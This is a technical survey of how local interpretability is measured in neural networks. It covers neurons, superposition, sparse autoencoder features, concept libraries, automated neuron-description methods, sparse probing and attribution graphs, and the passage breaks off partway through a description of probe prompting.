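# Measuring the local interpretability of neural networks

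## Model units, concepts and what a local score should measure

A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose parameters, called weights, are learned from data, so nobody specifies in advance what the trained network will compute at each step. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the network's internals. They propose a description of what some part of the network responds to, then check it against further inputs. A local interpretability score would rate, from 0 to 1, how well people can describe a chosen part using concepts they already have. No such score is generally accepted. The components of one exist, but researchers have mostly developed and reported them separately.

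### Neurons and directions

Much of this work starts from the neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one intermediate number in a feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. The output for each neuron is its activation. Some neurons are easy to describe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing that activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things.

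The activations of a whole layer form a vector *h*, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Any direction *w* in that space also gives one number per input, the dot product *w·h*, which can have a meaning that no single axis has. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a word embedding, where the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction. The paper mostly uses "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special, for instance by applying the nonlinear function to each axis separately. The architecture doesn't make the axes special in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the 512th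 coordinate of the residual stream is interpretable, though one can sensibly ask this about a well-chosen direction.

From here on, a *unit* is any part of a model that yields one number per input. For text, an input is usually a token (a word or part of one) together with the text before it. In a convolutional image network, a neuron outputs a grid of values. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) note in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often pool this grid into a single number, its average or maximum.

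### Three concepts in two neurons

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The best-known explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could store three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

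| Concept present | Activation of neuron A | Activation of neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| City name | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Date format | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Code token | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Neuron A is positive for city names and, more weakly, for code tokens. Neuron B is positive for city names and dates. Neither neuron can be described by a single concept, but the network loses no information as long as only one concept is present at a time. The dot product of the two activations with a concept's direction gives a reading of that concept's strength. A city name alone gives 1 along the city direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the false readings. If a city name and a date occur together, both read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three concepts occur, the activations cancel and every reading is zero. Such overlaps do little harm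 when the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

Elhage and colleagues found this behaviour in small networks trained to compress five artificial input properties into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each property absent from 80% of inputs), it stored four of them in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The nonlinear step helps the network recover properties stored this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of two sparse properties in a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best purely linear decoder leaves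 half of the variance unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could store its concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neuron axes, and each neuron would still respond to several concepts. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. In either case, a poor score for a neuron applies only to that neuron as a unit, and the network may still represent the concept cleanly along another direction.

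### Dictionary features and circuit fragments

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a layer's activations in order to find such directions. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

The encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list. Training minimises

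$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in *z*, so that only a few of its entries are nonzero on any one input, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Each dictionary entry is a *feature*, with its own activation, $z_i$, and its own direction, the *i*-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. A feature might, for instance, be active on passages where people relate personal experiences or opinions. Here "feature" means only the SAE's dictionary entry, which may or may not correspond to a property that the network itself represents. Elhage and colleagues, like much of the literature, use the word for the property. Barez and colleagues report that many features are far less polysemantic than neurons, which is the main reason for scoring them.

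A *circuit fragment* is a few units and the connections between them that carry out part of a computation. The standard example involves attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text. Given the sequence A B C A B, one head copies information about each token to the next position. A second head uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B, so that the model can predict C. An attention head outputs a vector rather than a single number, so scoring this fragment requires first choosing which directions in those vectors to treat as units.

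The *unit set*, *S*, is the group of units under study. It may be one neuron, fifty SAE features or the units of a fragment, and it must be chosen before scoring begins. Combining the scores for single units into one number for *S* is a separate problem.

### Concepts, libraries and probes

In everyday use a concept is a description such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather". To compare descriptions with activations, Yan and colleagues turn them into functions: a *concept* *c* takes an input *x* and returns a number *c(x)* between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. The number may come from human annotators, who mark 1 for present and 0 for absent, or from a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase. A *concept library*, *C*, is the set of candidates that a method may choose from, and a *probing dataset*, *D*, is the set of inputs on which it compares concepts with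 activations. Writing *f* for the unit's activation, they state the task as

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D)$$

In words, take the concept whose values resemble the unit's activations most closely on *D*, under some chosen measure of similarity.

Here, a *probe* is any fixed procedure that reads a unit's activations on chosen inputs and returns a concept with a score. It need not search a finite list. One common kind of probe shows a language model the text fragments on which a unit is most active and asks it for a description, such as "legal clauses". The library is then every description the language model could have written.

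Much of the literature uses "probe" more narrowly, for a classifier trained to predict a given concept from activations. This report calls that a "trained probe". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish identifying the roles of network components from identifying components for given roles. Probes as this report defines them do the first, and trained probes do the second. A trained probe can succeed by combining hundreds of neurons, even if none of them has a good description by itself.

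The library limits what any probe can find. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly than Yan and colleagues do, as a distinct and reusable piece of information that may have no natural human description. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point with AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, which could rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. A unit that tracks such a structure would score poorly against a library of familiar terms. A low score may therefore mean either that the unit is a jumble or that it tracks something coherent that *C* doesn't include.

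### Two meanings of "local"

"Local" here refers to a part of the model, whereas in most of explainable AI it refers to a single prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) follows the usual convention, in which local interpretability concerns specific decisions and global interpretability concerns the model's overall decision logic. One kind of local explanation in the paper is a set of input entries whose values determine the decision, whatever values the remaining entries take. For a refused loan, these entries might be the applicant's income and existing debts.

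The same work can be global in one usage and local in the other. Sharkey and colleagues describe early research that labelled neurons in image networks as a search for "global" explanations, because it concerned what a component does across a whole class of decisions. In the sense used here, labelling a neuron is local. Results do not carry over between the two senses either. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks, finding the smallest set of input entries that determines the output is computationally harder for one prediction than for all predictions at once, but this has no bearing on how hard it is to describe a neuron.

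### Four questions for a score

A score for *S* pools many inputs and supports a claim about what people can describe. It should therefore establish whether the concept fits better than chance, whether repeating the measurement gives the same concept, whether people can use the concept, and for which population of inputs these three results hold. Each of the four needs its own check, because for each there is a case that fails it but looks fine on the other three.

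High scores can arise by chance. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. A description of a feature from such an SAE can match its activations, recur when the procedure is repeated and be easy to read, yet its score is hardly evidence that the SAE learned anything about the network. Agreement between a unit and a concept also means little without the level expected by chance. Suppose a unit fires on 5% of inputs and a concept is present in 0.1% of them. If the two are unrelated, they still agree, both present or both absent, on 94.9% of inputs. Yan and colleagues simulate a unit with these rates that detects nine out of ten appearances of the concept, and its agreement is only 95.1%.

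Repetition matters most for rare concepts. In a probing dataset of 10,000 images, a concept found in one image in a thousand appears about ten times. Which ten images those are can decide which of two similar concepts becomes the unit's label, even though both may fit better than chance and people may find both equally clear. Yan and colleagues derive bounds on this kind of error. One common measure of fit is the probability that the unit is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. For this measure and the numbers above, their formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that the estimate lies within 0.43 of the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error may be much smaller. When language models write the descriptions, the results also vary for another reason. Feldhus and Kopf report that the descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on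 the choice of model.

Usability needs its own test because the formal definition of a concept allows any function from inputs to [0,1], including one that nobody could apply by hand. Feldhus and Kopf observe that a description can be accurate but incomprehensible. Such a description could match a unit on every protein in a stated database, on every rerun, without helping anyone. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the help directly, as the rate at which people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation minus the rate without it. The result will depend on who is tested, since an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor.

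A medical example shows why a local score should be reported with the population of inputs it covers. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model that predicts pneumonia, with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but in fact responds to markings specific to one hospital. Suppose that in the probing dataset the marked images are also the ones that show opacity. The opacity concept then fits the neuron far better than chance, does so again on every fresh sample of those images, and makes immediate sense to a radiologist, but it fails on images from elsewhere. Resampling from the first hospital would never reveal this failure, so the score can only be reported as covering images like the ones sampled.

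None of the four questions covers whether the network uses the unit. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature with a good description in words may not affect the network's output, and only an intervention, such as changing the activation and observing the effect, can test whether it does.

Published evaluations each cover only part of what a local score should measure. Feldhus and Kopf sort the measures for concept descriptions into five families: predicting activations from the description, checking which inputs activate the unit, checking the unit's effects on the output, comparing the description with a reference text, and asking people. Newer studies combine several of these, but none of the five families tests whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and Feldhus and Kopf still call for standardised benchmarks. Barez and colleagues include stability, along with faithful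 attribution, completeness, causal validity and human interpretability. They argue that no single dimension is enough and recommend reporting all five together, though they concede that their metrics are not the only correct ones.

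## How a library of concepts is matched to a single unit

Matching a unit to a concept requires a way to identify which inputs show that concept. Early automated methods used images labelled by hand. Later ones replaced the labels with a model trained on images and captions. For units in language models, another language model usually writes a description of the unit and then tests it on new text.

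### Labelled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its library, Broden, combines image collections in which annotators marked objects, parts of objects and materials pixel by pixel. It covers 584 kinds of object and 468 kinds of scene, but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The procedure for one unit of a convolutional network has five steps.

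1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all grid positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, *M*.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels *L* that carry a given concept label, using the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the whole dataset:

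$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

5. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, so the mask covers 5,000 of them, and a concept covers 10,000. An overlap of 600 pixels gives an IoU of 600/14,400, or 0.042. The unit then counts as a detector of the concept, although only 12% of its mask lies on the concept's pixels. The overlap is still far above chance, since two unrelated regions of these sizes would share about 50 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off affects how many detectors they find but not how the networks rank.

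Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered units that people had already been able to describe in AlexNet, an early image network, trained in this case to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The researchers attributed the poor result in the first layer to the library, because its colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there.

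Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are sensible units to label. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Such a rotation need not change what the network computes, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%. In this network, individual neurons therefore matched labelled concepts much better than random directions did.

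### Models trained on images and captions

Adding a concept to Broden requires someone to mark it in images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors, with an image's vector close to that of its caption. The method takes a network, any collection of images and any list of words or phrases, by default the 20,000 most common English words.

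CLIP first produces a vector for every image and every phrase. The dot product of an image's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the phrase suits the image. The method then records the unit's average activation on each image, compares these activations with each phrase's dot products across all images, and returns the phrase whose pattern is most similar.

Oikarinen and Weng found that plain cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images on which the unit is barely active. The best of the four similarity measures they tried gives higher scores to phrases that CLIP rates as likely for the unit's most active images, and subtracts a penalty for phrases that are likely in general. Without the penalty, a word such as "photo" could be the best match for many units.

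Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels against known answers by using the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class and the correct label is the class name. On a network trained to recognise places, they compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection, giving both methods the Broden images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect returned the exact class name for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection had access to the pixel labels. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons themselves and found 65.5% to be a good match on average.

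CLIP replaces the annotators, so its mistakes about what an image shows can end up in the labels. Oikarinen and Weng also note that the method sometimes gives a unit a concept that is too high-level.

### Descriptions written by language models

CLIP-Dissect picks each neuron's description from a list of concepts, whereas Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL. According to Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, GPT-4 was given the five text excerpts on which a neuron was most active and described what they had in common. It then used that description to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts, and the description scored higher the closer the predictions were to the real activations. Oikarinen and Weng warn that using GPT-4 both to write and to score the descriptions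 can inflate the result, because a model that misunderstands a concept when writing a description may misunderstand it in the same way when using it.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model units, applies this kind of pipeline to SAE features. The explainer receives only a handful of strongly activating examples and cannot test its description before answering. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds this testing step. GPT-5 receives ten excerpts and proposes four descriptions. For each description, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the description is right, and the system measures the feature's activation on that sentence. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or rewrites the description, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. At the end it combines the accepted descriptions, so a feature that responds to several things can receive a description with several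 parts.

SAGE's testing narrowed the description of one feature in the model Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia had described the feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but its activation stayed at zero when SAGE tried "won't" and "don't". The final description mentions only "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 for both. They had a language model write new sentences from each description and measured the share that raised the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. Across the twelve layers, this share averaged 0.30 for Neuronpedia and 0.59 for SAGE. The correlation between real activations and those predicted from the description rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. Part of the larger gain comes from how SAGE selects descriptions, since it keeps those that have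 already passed a very similar test.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use such tests to train the explainer itself. Their explainer sees no excerpts. It receives the feature's direction as a vector, which the system adds to the explainer's own residual stream at a placeholder in a fixed prompt. The vector has to have the right length, so the explainer is a version of the model under study. Training has two stages:

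- The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions, using between 10,000 and 40,000 features depending on the model and layer.
- It then writes six descriptions for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four short texts from each description, and the description's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces. Training makes the best-scoring description more likely and a weaker one less likely. A second round repeats this with the improved explainer.

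He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on 300 unseen features per layer. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 58.4% of the sentences written from its descriptions activated the feature strongly, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Its advantage over GPT-5's descriptions was 5.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 9.7. The true advantage may be slightly smaller, because the paper gives GPT-5's result as 52.5% in this comparison but 54.5% in its main table. Three annotators also used the descriptions to pick which of two texts activated a feature, for 50 features, where guessing would get 25 right. On average they were right for 43.7 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's defaults.

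Rewarding high activations can make descriptions worse by another measure. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, more of the generated sentences activated the feature. But the descriptions became worse at identifying the text that the model writes when the feature is artificially amplified. They suggest that the explainer was converging on narrow triggers and losing part of the broader meaning. SAGE and SAEExplainer share a corresponding author, Mengnan Du, so they are not fully independent evidence that testing improves descriptions.

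### When one description is not enough

All of these methods can fail on a unit that responds to several things, or to something that no single entry in the library covers. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection by joining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The formula for one unit is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts from the best single concepts, adds one concept to each, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats.

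On the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, the average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The formulas also gave some units more accurate labels. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, enough to pass its cut-off. The ten-concept formula for that unit includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with their formulas and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

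A higher IoU doesn't mean that a unit does something useful. In the scene network, the model tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated well-described units (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas repeated the analysis on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using a library of mostly common words and parts of speech, and found a correlation of −0.60. A unit that simple word rules describe well probably relies on a shortcut, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

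These formulas treat a unit as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that this discards too much information, and that looking only at the strongest activations discards even more. They switched off each neuron of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 0.2% of images on which a neuron was most active accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. CLIP-Dissect's preferred similarity measure uses roughly the top 0.2% of images.

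They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the predicted activation on image *x*, and $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$, taken from either human labels or an image-text model similar to CLIP. A regression over the whole library first finds which concepts help predict the activations. A search then builds a short list from the most promising concepts, at each step adding the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve the prediction only slightly.

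For one neuron in ResNet-50, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The neuron also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would conclude that it detects snow.

For language models, two recent methods give several descriptions of each unit. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and group them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster using the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most strongly. If the five descriptions are nearly the same, Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit has a single meaning.

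Kopf and colleagues score each description by the probability that the unit is more active on a text written to fit the description than on a random text, so chance is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. The mean over all five was 0.65, almost the same as the 0.64 for the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. This supports the claim that PRISM usually finds one good description, but not that a typical neuron has five concepts, which would require all five descriptions to score well. PRISM's best description doesn't always score higher than those of other methods, although Kopf and colleagues write that it does. For SAE features from the Gemma Scope collection, their table gives 0.54 for PRISM's best description and 0.58 for Output-Centric, a rival method, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

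*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o drafts a broad description of a neuron and splits it into separate conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. GPT-4o then rewrites one condition from each group for up to five rounds, keeping the version that best predicts the neuron's activations on other text. The method found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The correlation between predicted and real activations was roughly 0.05 to 0.10 higher with the rewriting step than without it. The paper compares NeuronScope with another method only through examples.

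One of these examples shows why it is risky to count each description as a separate concept. The other method described a neuron in Llama as responding to the names of certain American cities, most mentioned alongside a university. NeuronScope returned three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (one of those cities), towns with notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, and a text that mentions Rolla and its university fits all three. The neuron could easily have one concept, described at three levels of generality.

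### Closed and open libraries

Network Dissection has a *closed* library, meaning a fixed list of concepts. Bau and colleagues name this as a limitation, as does *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions. CLIP-Dissect's library is also closed, though much larger and easier to extend. When a language model writes the descriptions instead, the vocabulary is *open*.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the library matters by running CLIP-Dissect on the same classifier with the same images and changing only the library. The neurons again came from the last layer, so the correct label for each was its class name. The scores below are cosine similarities between the returned label and the class name, computed with a language model that compares meanings. Identical phrases score 1.

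| Library | Similarity to the true class name |
|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The method is almost always right when the library includes the class names, but with a library of 20,000 common words it often gives only a closely related word. The results with general word lists are a more realistic guide for hidden units, because no list is known to contain the right answer for them. Adding words also has a drawback, since a larger library makes a good match by chance more likely.

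Mu and Andreas describe one unit as a detector of vertical rails, but Broden has no label for that concept, and their search returned the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The following invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose again that there are a million pixels and the unit's mask covers 5,000 of them.

| Description | Pixels covered | Shared with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
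| Fire escape | 3,000 | 900 | 0.13 |
| Bus | 4,000 | 800 | 0.10 |
| Cradle | 2,000 | 600 | 0.09 |
| Fire escape OR bus OR cradle | 9,000 | 2,300 | 0.20 |
| Vertical rails (not in the library) | 6,000 | 4,500 | 0.69 |
| Parts of buildings and vehicles (not in the library) | 200,000 | 4,800 | 0.02 |

Network Dissection would label this unit "fire escape". The cut-off would not reject the label, because its IoU of 0.13 is more than three times the required 0.04. The formula fits better, but it misses more than half of the mask, and the missed part might lie on balconies, fences and banisters. Someone using either the label or the formula would wrongly predict that the unit does not activate on a new photograph of a banister. The scores would also be misleading, because an IoU of 0.13 or 0.20 suggests that people can describe the unit only loosely, when two words describe it well.

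Mu and Andreas got the right answer by looking at the images. A language model that can view images might also write "vertical rails", since it doesn't depend on Broden's list. But it might just as well write "parts of buildings and vehicles", which covers 96% of the mask. That phrase would pass a test that uses only the images that most strongly activate the unit, because it would look right for almost all of them. The IoU penalizes the phrase because it also counts the 195,200 pixels where the phrase applies but the unit is inactive.

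Vague descriptions of this kind occur in practice. He et al. discuss a feature in Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia describes as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML written from that description did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a sentence written from it activated the feature strongly.

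To measure how often different features receive similar descriptions, He et al. compared 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B in pairs. They took the 10% of pairs whose directions were least alike and counted how many had descriptions among the most similar 10% of all pairs. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, about 10% would. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which is worse than assigning descriptions at random. It was 6.7% for descriptions by Claude and 3.7% for SAEExplainer. In one such pair, Neuronpedia described the features as technical terms for web development and technical terms for databases. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS code for styling pages, and the second as code that sets up and fills a database.

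## Assigning a concept to a group of units or a circuit fragment

Some concepts can only be recognised by reading several units together. Suppose unit 1 is active whenever concept A or concept B is present, and unit 2 is active whenever B or C is present. Labelling either unit "B" would be inaccurate, because each is active about as often for its other concept. But when both units are active, B is probably present.

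Suppose unit 1 responds to concept A or B, and unit 2 to B or C. Both units being active doesn't guarantee that B is present, because A and C can occur together and activate both units without B. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, B is present in about 50% of the inputs that activate unit 1 and in 99% of those that activate both units. If each appears in 30% of inputs, the figures are 59% and 83%. Joint activation reliably indicates B only if the concepts are rare or if A and C cannot occur together.

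Two-word phrases in text meet the second condition, since only one such phrase can end at a given position. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model, one of a family of small open language models. Each neuron was more active on "social security" than on phrases with only one of those words, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

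When Gurnee and colleagues compared each phrase only with phrases that shared one of its words, they found many single neurons that looked like almost perfect detectors. Testing on a wide range of text revealed that these neurons also responded to unrelated phrases.

### Trained probes and their penalties

A trained probe can find such combinations. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the concept is present,

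$$p(c \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on inputs labelled for the concept.

To find a concept for a unit set *S*, one can train a probe for each concept in the library, using only the units in *S*, and choose the concept whose probe does best on new inputs. Repeating this with each unit alone shows whether the group does better than its individual units.

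If the researcher also wants the trained probe to pick the units from a whole layer, the result depends on the penalty that keeps the weights small during fitting. In an invented example, when the concept is present, three units have activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and their weighted total must reach 2. Otherwise, all three activations are 0. Many sets of weights meet this requirement, and the penalty determines which set the probe learns. An L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, an L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, and an elastic-net penalty combines the two, here in equal parts.

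| Penalty | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 | Weight on unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Elastic net | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0 |

An L1 penalty puts all the weight on the single most efficient unit. L2 spreads the weight over all three, even the one that hardly responds. Elastic net keeps the two informative units and drops the third. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes the same pattern in published work, where researchers have used L1 to find a few specialised neurons, L2 to find groups that carry a concept jointly, and elastic net to find both. A finding that one neuron holds a concept may therefore depend as much on the choice of penalty as on the network.

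Ranking units by weight can also mislead because a unit whose activations are ten times larger contributes the same amount with a tenth of the weight. Sajjad and colleagues note that the spread of activations differs greatly between layers, and they recommend putting all units on a common scale first. They also warn that a trained probe may memorise the labels instead of detecting a concept in the units. Researchers use control tasks to check for this.

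### Sparse probing

Fixing the group's size is a more direct way to keep it small. A *k-sparse probe* can give a nonzero weight to at most *k* neurons. A layer of 2,000 neurons has 1.3 billion subsets of three, too many to fit a probe to each, so Gurnee and colleagues, who used these probes, first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the concept. For small *k*, they then used an optimisation algorithm that finds the provably best subset of these. For larger *k*, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated, going from 256 neurons down to one.

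They applied the method to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to more than 100 concepts, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations. Their main measure was the F1 score on unseen inputs:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the trained probe's flagged inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that the probe flags.

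In the early layers, groups of highly polysemantic neurons represented phrases such as "social security". In the middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but not for every concept. For instance, a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, where a small one has a single neuron for capital letters. The largest of these models was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models may behave differently.

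A high F1 score can also be misleading. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the other activations came from section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

If one neuron predicts a concept poorly and several predict it well, the group may be carrying the concept in any of three ways.

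| How the group carries the concept | Example | What each neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint coding | The phrase "social security" | Many unrelated phrases |
| Union | Athletes | One sport |
| Intersection | Living female soccer players | Living people, women or soccer |

In a union or an intersection, every neuron has a usable description, whereas in joint coding only the group does. The concept of a union or an intersection can therefore be written as a formula like those of Mu and Andreas. Gurnee and colleagues point out that unions are easy to recognise, because only one of the sport neurons is active for any given athlete. Intersections are harder to tell apart from joint coding, because several neurons are active in both cases. A high score for a group is therefore more informative when reported with the scores and descriptions of its individual units.

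### Attribution graphs and supernodes

The units of a circuit fragment usually lie in different layers and affect one another, so a description must also cover those effects. Researchers map these effects with an *attribution graph*, which traces how a model arrived at one number on one prompt. That number is usually a logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before converting these scores into probabilities.

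Many attribution graphs rely on a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, explain that it replaces a feed-forward layer with a sum of a few features. For the prompt under study, researchers also hold fixed the pattern in which attention heads move information. What remains is simple enough to split into separate contributions. In the notation of Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, slightly simplified, the direct contribution of feature *j* to a feature *i* in a later layer is

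$$a_j\,(d_j \cdot e_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature *j* on this prompt, $d_j$ is the direction feature *j* writes to the residual stream, and $e_i$ is the direction feature *i* reads from the residual stream. If the activation is 3 and the dot product of $d_j$ and $e_i$ is 0.4, feature *j* adds 1.2 to the input of feature *i*. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, features and output logits, and its connections are these contributions.

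Such a graph can contain more than 600 features even for a short factual prompt. To make it readable, researchers group features with similar roles into *supernodes*, with names such as "Texas" or "say a capital". They have mostly done this by hand, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) estimates that it takes an expert about two hours per prompt.

Birardi's *probe prompting* automates much of the work. For a prompt about the capital of Texas, where the model answers "Austin", the method works as follows.

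1. Keep the features with the most influence on the answer, 39 in this case.
2. Have a language model propose relevant concepts and write 5 to 10 new prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content, for instance from Texas to California. A person reviews them.
3. Record each feature's activation on every new prompt, including the token on which it is highest and how concentrated it is.
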